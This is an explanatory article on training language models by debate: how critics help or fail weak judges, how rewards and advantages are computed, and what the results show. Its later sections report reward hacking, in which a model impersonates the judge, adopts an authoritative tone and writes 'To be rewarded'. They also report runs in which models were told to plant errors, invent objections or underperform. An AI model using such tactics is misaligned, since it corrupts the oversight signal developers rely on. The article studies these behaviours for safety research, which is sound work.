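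When nothing was hidden from the judge, the gains from debate mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than alone, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse than alone. Extending the debate from one round to three made no significant difference for any of these judges.

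Debate looked more promising for training when the arguing model could choose its own answer. In open consultancy, where the model has no opponent, judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Rewards from such judges would reinforce the model's existing mistakes. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

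Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were handicapped by their training, since developers usually tune models to answer questions directly and seldom to weigh two sides. They also noted that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side. Neither point explains why some judges gained and others lost.

### When the critic knows better than the judge

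Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their set-up resembles the basic protocol, with further speeches from both sides. The main difference is that the critic can agree with the proposer and isn't rewarded for objecting. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

They used 976 competitive-programming problems, on which a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and solution.

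Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge here. Suppose the proposer solves 74 of 100 problems. A judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate and worthless as a source of reward. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

where hits are the answers that rightly received that verdict and errors are all the judge's mistakes, in either direction. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values. The judge that accepts everything gets 148/174, or 0.85, for the verdict "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

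The next table applies this to one pairing from the experiment, with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic and Qwen3.5-35B as judge. The counts are the published error rates, rounded to whole answers out of 100.

| Who classifies the answers | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, seeing only the solution | 69 | 5 | 17 | 9 | 0.66 |
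| Critic | 70 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Judge, after the debate | 71 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 0.83 |

The judge alone accepts 17 of the 26 wrong answers, while the critic accepts only 7. After the debate, the judge does nearly as well as the critic. In the pairing of gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, the critic was the worse classifier. Per 100 solutions, it endorsed about 17 wrong ones, while the judge alone accepted only 13, so a judge that followed that critic would have become less accurate.

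Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This condition held on three of their five pairings, and debate produced a significant gain over consultancy only on those three. The critic and judge scores below follow from the published error rates.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
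|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.74 | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 points (not significant) |

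In every pairing, the debating model could solve more problems than the judge and was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Debate helped the judge in only three of the five pairings, so these two conditions aren't enough for a judge to gain.

Debate helped mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, it cut wrong acceptances as a share of all verdicts by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. These errors do the most harm in training because they reward the policy for a wrong solution, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains, at least on code. With two independent consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen judge improved by an insignificant 2 points and the smaller one got worse.

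The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The puzzle results come from 120 questions, and the plausible range for the Opus pairing is 6 to 26 points. On the first Qwen pairing, the judge's original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. Removing them raised the judge's score under consultancy but barely changed its score under debate, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable. When they also replaced the judge with the 122B model, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. Again, the gain shrank because the judge had less to learn from debate, not because debate had got worse.

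### Whether the judge checks the critic's objection

A better critic helps only if the judge takes its objections into account. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, with n points and subtree sizes that add up to a requested total. The proposer's program refused totals smaller than n, but the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for instance, the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so a total of 3 or 4 is impossible, yet the program would try to produce it. The judge had accepted the program without the critic after re-running the sample inputs, but with the critic it worked through a new three-point case, saw the mismatch and rejected the program.

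The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. The critic correctly warned that a short program would fail when its input was 0. The judge wrote a table of test cases that included 0, but it credited the program with a special rule for 0 that wasn't in the code. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the transcripts and mark whether the judge had done its own checking. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings had checked 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking.

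A weaker judge may gain from a debate only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. The experiment can't separate these two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. Five pairings are also few to support a general rule, and no person verified the AI reviewer's labels. Still, the second condition seems plausible even without this evidence, since a judge that believes critics without checking can't tell a true objection from an invented one.

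Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This matches the 2024 finding that more rounds don't help, although Kenton and colleagues later found that a rebuttal helped in training with a deliberately weakened judge.

A developer could measure the gap between critic and judge before using debate as a reward, but only on questions with trustworthy answers. These are hard to find even for code. In an earlier experiment on a benchmark called BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges much worse, raising the rate at which they accepted failing programs from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions specified a series of dates including both endpoints, so 1 to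 10 January should give ten dates, but the test counted only nine as correct. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted programs that then failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. For the fuzzy tasks that debate is meant for, there may be no answer key, and nobody has shown that the condition holds for them.

### People and AI models as judges

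Most of the hope for debate concerns human judges, while RLAIF uses models as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judge on the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Judges picked a statement before the debate and again afterwards, so the experiment measured whether they changed their minds. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part, all recruited online and none chosen for expertise.

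In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who instead questioned a single consultant assigned to one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The individual changes suggest that the debate group did more than drift back up to the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement, 19 switched after the debate, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one did. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 who began with the wrong statement switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who began with the right one switched away from it, as one would expect if persuasion had nothing to do with truth. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

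These results are still modest. After a debate, people were wrong more than four times in ten, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance with samples this small. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote.

For AI judges, the outcome depended on the model.

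| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were statistically significant. A panel of seven AI judges was no more accurate than a panel of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

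The paper's title overstates the contrast. Five of the six models in the table already knew most of the facts, so they were far more accurate than the people before and after the debate and had little room to improve. To create more room, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either a correct or a mistaken general view of the subject. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but hardly helped the other three large models. These results are hard to interpret because Carro and colleagues also told the judges to keep their assigned view unless the arguments against it were strong, so a judge that didn't change its view may just have been following instructions.

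Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. The 2024 results fit this, since the weakest judge and the judge equal to the debaters both lost accuracy. The results with human judges fit less well, because the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the largest. A judge's ability to check an argument may matter more than the gap in general ability. A person who knows nothing about supersonic flight can still notice that one side has named an aircraft and a date and the other hasn't answered.

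Success with human judges is therefore weak evidence that debate will help a model that replaces them. The model may have more knowledge than they do and still respond worse to arguments, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done here. A developer needs to know how well the chosen model judges when paired with a particular critic, and this may change because training changes the critic.

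## How is a model trained by debate, step by step?

In debate training, a model writes a short debate with itself, a judge votes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights. This cycle repeats many times. The Google DeepMind protocol that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 is one example. Other protocols differ mainly in who speaks when and how they use the verdict to adjust the weights.

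### From a question to two rewards

An episode begins when the model receives a mathematics problem and the proposer's prompt. In this prompt, Kenton and colleagues warn the model that an opponent will search for any error, and that the judge may be weaker at the task and will rely on the explanation. After writing a solution, the same model gets the critic's prompt and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In the longer version, it then returns to the proposer's role and writes a rebuttal, also with a word limit. In both roles, it can reason in a section hidden from the judge and the other role.

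The judge decides whether the proposer's original final answer is correct, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning should win. The proposer can't use the rebuttal to change its answer. This rule makes some debates harder to judge, because the answer may still be right when the critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out.

Averaging the judge's eight votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge would accept a given solution 75% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single vote and 0.15 for the average of eight.

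With six of the eight votes, the proposer earns r = 0.75 and the critic 1 − r = 0.25. Suppose the limit was 100 words and the critique ran to 130. Kenton and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the excess. They don't give its size, but at 0.005 per word it would be 30 × 0.005 = 0.15, leaving the critic with 0.10 and the proposer still with 0.75. At this rate, exceeding the limit raises the critic's reward only if it wins more than one extra vote for every 25 words over. Format errors are penalized more heavily. A response without a valid reasoning section gets −1 instead of its usual reward, and a solution without a properly marked final answer also gets a negative reward.

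### From a reward to a change in the weights

Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm, but the published algorithms for this kind of training are mostly variations on the policy gradient. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, wrote it out for a single model that plays both sides of simple games such as a small version of poker. For one turn, the update is

change in θ = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x)

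Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the role's input (its prompt, the question and any earlier turns), and y for the text it wrote. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) raises that probability fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The advantage A is how much better the turn did than expected. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

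The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, A = R − b. Without a baseline, a policy whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1 would never get a negative signal, so even a poor critique that earned 0.1 would become slightly more likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates vary less.

In debate, each role needs its own baseline. Suppose the proposer usually earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With a common baseline of 0.5, an ordinary solution would get an advantage of +0.25 and an ordinary critique −0.25, just because of their roles. With baselines of 0.75 and 0.25, both get zero. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of past rewards for each role in each game and subtract it from the reward. When they trained without separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 steps and left its thinking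 sections empty.

Rewards of r and 1 − r don't cancel out when one network receives both, because each applies to different text written under a different prompt. The proposer's reward changes how likely the model is to write that solution when asked to solve the problem, and the critic's reward changes how likely it is to write that critique when asked to attack the solution.

### Finding out which turn earned the reward

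An average for each role doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common remedy, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, this also saves memory, because older methods need a second network to predict rewards.

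Group comparison is fair only if all the responses answer the same prompt, and in a debate only the opening turns do. If a model plays eight separate debates on one question, it writes eight different solutions, so each critique responds to a different solution. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each later turn is then in a group of one, with nothing to compare it to. When a critic wins such a debate, the reward alone doesn't show whether the critique was good or the solution was bad.

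Kenton and colleagues deal with this by branching each debate at a single turn. For each question, the program picks one turn at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, as a fixed prefix, then writes several independent responses at the chosen turn. It writes any later turns once for each response, and each resulting debate gets its own verdict. Only the responses at the chosen turn contribute to the update.

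The table applies this to the problem about the secretary's letters, where the correct answer is 704 and the tempting wrong one is 128. The votes are invented, the groups have only four members, and the word penalty is the one assumed above.

| Chosen turn | Response | Votes for proposer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of a fixed solution answering 128 | Points out that letter 9 may arrive late in the afternoon | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.600 |
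| | Calls the solution a disaster, in 130 words | 6 of 8 | 0.100 | −0.175 |
| | Complains about the wording of the question | 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.150 |
| | Concedes | 8 of 8 | 0.000 | −0.275 |
| Solution | 704, followed by a weak critique | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.250 |
| | 704, followed by a misleading critique | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.125 |
| | 128, followed by a weak critique | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | +0.125 |
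| | 128, followed by the critique about letter 9 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.500 |

In the first group, all four critics faced the same solution, so the differences in reward come from the critiques and from chance variation in the votes. The average, 0.275, estimates what a critic can expect to earn from this position. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for working out which part of an output earned the reward, gives the general formula. The value of a partial text h is approximately

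V(h) ≈ (1/K) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)

where the R's are the rewards from K separate continuations of h. *VinePPO* (2024) used the same idea within a single solution, to find which steps of reasoning mattered. It works well for language models because researchers can restart a model at any point by feeding the partial text back in, which is difficult in most other settings for reinforcement learning.

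Some noise remains in the second group because each solution received only one critique. A wrong answer with a weak critique got the same advantage as a correct answer with a misleading one. Averaging helps here too. The two solutions answering 704 gained about 0.19 on average, and the two answering 128 lost as much. This difference depends on critics hurting wrong answers more than right ones, which is what debate is supposed to achieve.

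Another group of researchers built a similar protocol at the same time, called Propose-Critique-Decide, which calculates advantages more simply. For each question, the model plays eight complete debates. The algorithm subtracts the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward, and does the same for the critics, so every debate trains both roles. With groups of eight and no rebuttal, training on eight solutions and eight critiques requires generating only those, whereas the fixed-prefix method requires generating nine solutions and sixteen critiques.

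The saving makes the critic's signal less precise. When the two rewards in a debate add up to 1, the critic's advantage is exactly the negative of the proposer's:

(1 − r) − average of (1 − r) = −(r − average of r)

If the judge would have rejected a solution anyway, even a weak critique of it gets full credit. An excellent critique that wins three votes against a strong solution may lose credit because other critics in the group had weaker solutions to criticize. This should even out over many debates, but the critic is likely to learn more slowly from each debate.

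### Turns, sides and the last word

In the basic DeepMind protocol, the critic has an advantage because it speaks last. Kenton and colleagues note that the critic can adapt its attack to a particular solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. They see this as partly desirable, since training keeps only the proposer's opening answer and a demanding opponent makes that answer better supported. Adding a rebuttal gives the proposer the last word, but it makes each debate longer and reduces the share of training spent on opening answers from a half to a third, because the program picks among three turns instead of two. The rebuttal brought no benefit with the standard judge. The longer version of Propose-Critique-Decide has four turns and gives the last word back to the critic.

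Debaters can also speak simultaneously. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge saw the two sides in random order. This format removes the advantage of speaking last, but it also leaves both final speeches unanswered.

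Their debates had two proposals, one for each side, as in the original design by Irving and colleagues. This lets the judge compare answers instead of deciding whether one is good enough. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater one of two given answers, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. If the debaters choose freely, they may choose the same answer. Propose-Critique-Decide reports that two copies of a model often wrote nearly the same solution, then agreed or argued about minor details. A single proposal with a critic guarantees disagreement and lets the proposer learn to choose better answers.

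Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup with two proposed solutions and no critic. The judge picked the solution it thought was better, which received a reward of 1, while the other received 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. Instead, the judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the policy learned to exploit this even faster than in ordinary one-player training.

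If the critic were allowed to agree with the proposer, it would no longer have an incentive to attack correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues allow this with untrained debaters. Using the rule in training would be risky because the two roles could win together, so both would gain when the judge accepted a wrong answer. In preliminary DeepMind runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than one-player training.

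The other main restriction on the debaters is a length limit. Kenton and colleagues limit only the visible critique and rebuttal, because critics without a limit won by writing at length. The critic's private reasoning has no limit, so it can still search thoroughly for errors, but it may be unable to make the judge see an error that takes more than 150 words to explain. In Propose-Critique-Decide, the limit of 768 tokens also covers private reasoning, which reduces the compute needed for training but gives the critic less room to find errors.

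### Weights, judges and computing costs

Sharing one network between the roles saves memory and keeps the opponents evenly matched, because whenever the model gets better at one role, it faces a stronger opponent in the other. But learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate networks would avoid this, although Kenton and colleagues estimate that they would double the memory needed.

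The best direct comparison of shared and separate weights comes from models trained to cooperate. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to work in pairs, for example with one writing code and the other writing tests for it. For their smallest model, separate weights were better by 1 to 3 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, while shared weights were better by 4 points on one set of mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharing helps when the roles need similar skills. Solving a problem and finding errors in a solution require overlapping skills, which favours sharing in debate, but nobody has published the same comparison for opponents.

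The judge stays frozen in most debate training, so that the reward keeps the same meaning and the judge doesn't drift towards whatever the debaters write. However, a frozen judge can't learn to resist a trick once the debaters have found it. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described the alternative of training the judge extensively on debates about questions with known answers. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on about 1,600 transcripts with verdicts from human judges, then froze it. Before the fine-tuning, the model had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Both approaches need trustworthy verdicts to train on, and these are scarce for fuzzy tasks.

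Training two players at once is also less stable, because each is adapting to an opponent that keeps changing. To compensate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value they used for one player. Only about half of each batch trains the proposer's solutions, so debate takes more steps to reach its best accuracy, and each step involves writing critiques as well as solutions. This extra computation is needed only during training, not when the finished model is used.

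### Cheaper stand-ins for reinforcement learning

For these reasons, researchers have looked for ways to study debate training without a full reinforcement learning run. Arnesen and colleagues used a form of direct preference optimization (DPO) because it is easier to set up and tune. Standard DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and trains the model to favour the better response more than the original model did.

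To make the pairs, the researchers picked one debater as the target and had it write two speeches at each of its turns. Two openings with two follow-ups each give four complete debates and three pairs of speeches: one pair of openings and two pairs of follow-ups. After each debate, the judge reported its confidence in the target's side. An opening's score was the average confidence over the two debates that contained it. This uses the same principle as fixing a prefix and letting the debates diverge from it, with groups of two.

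Ordinary DPO would use only the fact that one speech scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the gap, by setting a target probability for preferring speech 0 to speech 1:

P = σ(7 × (score of speech 0 − score of speech 1))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one opening led to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the other to 0.5 and 0.3, their scores are 0.7 and 0.4. The target is then σ(2.1), or about 0.89, so training pushes the model to favour the first opening strongly but not absolutely. If the scores were 0.7 and 0.68, the target would be only 0.53.

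They ran two rounds of this with an 8-billion-parameter model, and each round added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 reading questions. The opponent therefore improved only between rounds, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes at every step. They also assigned the sides, so the model learned to argue for an answer but not to choose one. For DeepMind's kind of training, the work mainly shows that models can learn to win debates from a judge's verdicts alone.

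In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the chosen response is a rough substitute for what the model would have learned to write through training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, extended this method to both sides of a debate. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge estimates the probability that the solution is correct for each complete debate. The researchers then work backwards, selecting the rebuttal first, then the critique, then the solution.

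Suppose solution A scores 0.9 after one critique and 0.3 after another, while solution B scores 0.6 and 0.5. If the critic picks at random, A averages 0.6 and B 0.55, so the proposer does best with A. If the critic picks its most damaging critique, A falls to 0.3 and B only to 0.5, so B is the better choice. Strengthening the proposer and the critic separately is hard when both share one network, but researchers can do it by changing how many samples each side may choose from.

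Best-of-N isn't always cheaper than training. The full tree takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the 28 questions in the main experiments would cost about $14,000 at that rate. Propose-Critique-Decide estimated $250 for 100 training steps with a much smaller model. But best-of-N lets outside researchers test protocols on strong models they can't train, and reuse the same samples for many comparisons.

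It also leaves out some of what training does. Selection can only find behaviour the model already shows occasionally, while reinforcement learning can build up a strategy that was extremely rare at the start. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning a trick on some questions and using it on all the others. One such trick, impersonating the judge, spread to nearly all of the DeepMind baseline's solutions.

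These gaps may explain a disagreement about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic usually helped, but that choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear difference. In preliminary DeepMind runs, debates against a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. A fixed critic may work against the solutions a model writes now but fail against those the model would learn to write after many steps of training against that critic. But the best-of-N debaters also had no private reasoning, so their critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which may have left few good critiques to choose from.

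## Does debate training produce better answers?

Debate training has produced somewhat more accurate answers than training with the same judge but no critic, at least in mathematics. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A more useful difference appeared as training continued, when the accuracy of the model trained without a critic fell while the debate model's stayed near its peak. Earlier experiments couldn't have found either effect, since the researchers told each debater which answer to defend.

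### Early attempts with assigned answers

In 2023, Anthropic trained copies of Claude 2 to debate questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge could not see the story. The researchers cut each question to two answers, and one copy argued for each without seeing the other's argument. A program checked whether quotations came from the story. Each argument's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, so one side gained what the other lost. The researchers used 1,586 questions for training and another 500 for testing.

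Over 50 training steps, the debaters got better at winning, and the judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But Anthropic was also training the main judge, using the correct answers, and the 73.1% and 77.7% figures are averages over the same set of debaters, so the rise is evidence that the judge improved but doesn't establish that better debaters helped it. The researchers found no clear difference in the judge's accuracy when they compared stronger debaters with weaker ones.

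Arnesen and colleagues found such a difference a year later, with a frozen judge. On 433 test questions, their fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play training. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when reading its debates. They also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge with no opponent arguing back. After training, the judge sided with the consultant about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

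During training, the debater nearly doubled the amount it quoted from the story, while the consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in the consultant's second speech were repeated from its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had not been used in their training. The correlation between results with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Having an opponent seems to have discouraged tricks that work on just one judge.

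Most of the gain from debate apparently came from reading the evidence for both answers. There was little sign that the debaters helped by refuting each other. Averaged over all versions of the models, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% with one consultant. Single-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. In the later mathematics experiments, the critic has no rival answer to present, so it helps mainly by finding flaws in the proposer's answer.

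### Peak accuracy in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They randomly set aside half for testing. The policy and the frozen judge were the Gemini models from the letters example. The researchers compared training with a judge alone, with a critic and a judge, and with RLVR. RLVR needs the correct answers, so its results are an approximate upper limit for the other two methods.

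| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player and a judge | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Proposer, critic and judge | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| RLVR | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Knowing the answers was worth 4.7 points of accuracy over the judge alone, and debate recovered a little under half of that gap:

gap recovered = (debate − one player) / (RLVR − one player) = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

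This percentage is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if only RLVR's true peak were at the lower end of its own. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although an easy problem tends to produce several correct answers.

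Comparing peaks also favours single-player training. The researchers found each run's peak by checking its answers throughout training. A developer who uses a model judge because there is no answer key couldn't do this, and would probably stop too early or too late. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, so stopping late made little difference. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point gain, which seems right for any task where nobody can measure accuracy directly.

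### How the single-player model fooled its judge

The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to track whether the judge could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones. MCC combines four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (TP), incorrect answers it rejects (TN), incorrect answers it accepts (FP) and correct answers it rejects (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

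An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. The invented numbers below illustrate such a fall for 100 answers, 73 of which are correct at both stages.

| Stage | Correct accepted | Correct rejected | Incorrect accepted | Incorrect rejected | Average reward | MCC |
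|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 66 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Late | 72 | 1 | 24 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The reward has risen by 0.21 although the answers are no better. Early on, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 33% of incorrect ones, which gives the policy a strong incentive to be correct. Later, it accepts 99% of correct answers and 89% of incorrect ones, which removes most of that incentive. The judge's accuracy understates this damage, because it falls only from 84 to 75 of the 100 answers.

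In the single-player runs, MCC fell steadily. The proposer impersonated the judge or a critic, adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its solution to the letters problem ended in fragments such as "Easy win" and "To be rewarded". The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

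Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, RLVR's test results worsened much more than the single-player model's reward did. Even with the full data, RLVR had a much larger gap between training and test rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a mathematical technique may apply to only a few problems, whereas a weakness in the judge is much the same for every question. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to fool it on any problem.

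Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a more extreme case on grade-school mathematics. Zhou trained Qwen3 models using a model's verdicts on its own kind of answers as the reward, while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of all answers were correct, a gap of 74 points. Zhou points out that this gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, which was 80% here. The DeepMind baseline was 73% accurate at its peak, so its gap there could be at most 27 points. Judge hacking can therefore do the most damage on tasks the policy usually gets wrong.

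With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the habit of impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that accuracy peaked higher because the reward stayed tied to correctness, which gave the proposer more time to learn mathematics before it turned to persuasion. They haven't established this, and they don't know why accuracy didn't reach RLVR's level. The judge may be hard to convince of true objections. In a separate experiment with known answers, a critic learned to recognise incorrect solutions reasonably well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict.

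Simpler remedies didn't work. Asking the proposer to write numbered steps of limited length, which should have been easier to check, led to a lower peak in accuracy than ordinary single-player training and a faster decline afterward, perhaps because following the format took effort that the model needed for the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions to compare also led to faster hacking, as described earlier.

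### A weaker judge and a proposer told to be wrong

Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The weakened judge, which gave short verdicts without reasoning first, could seldom solve a problem itself and had to rely on what the debaters wrote. With this judge, single-player training had the lowest MCC and accuracy, debate with a critique did better on both, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal did best. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge and a critique alone.

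MCC was lower with the weakened judge and a rebuttal than with the standard judge and a critique, but it declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. That would be encouraging for supervising models much stronger than their judges, but the evidence comes from weakening one judge in one way. Both debaters also resorted to capital letters and bluster, so their rebuttals were poor examples of honest argument.

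Another set of runs tested whether training would correct a model that started out trying to mislead. The proposer's prompt told it to solve the problem in private, plant a subtle error that changed the final answer, and convince the judge that the wrong answer was right. At first, accuracy was very low and the deception was clumsy. One response included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the proposer began to ignore the instruction, and accuracy climbed to about the same peak as with the normal prompt. Debate again kept the judge reliable for longer than single-player training did.

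The likely explanation is that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a planted error. Single-player training also overrode the instruction, so debate wasn't necessary for that. With the weakened judge, the misleading prompt delayed reward hacking, apparently because the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. In another version with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge often believed it, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the usual level.

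These runs show that rewards can overcome an instruction, but that is a fairly mild test. A model might also have learned to give wrong answers in earlier training, or might deliberately avoid trying strategies that would change it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran debate training on a model first trained to answer wrongly, and its accuracy recovered. Recovery was slower on a topic where the prompt told the model to underperform, and also slower when debates were longer.

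### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

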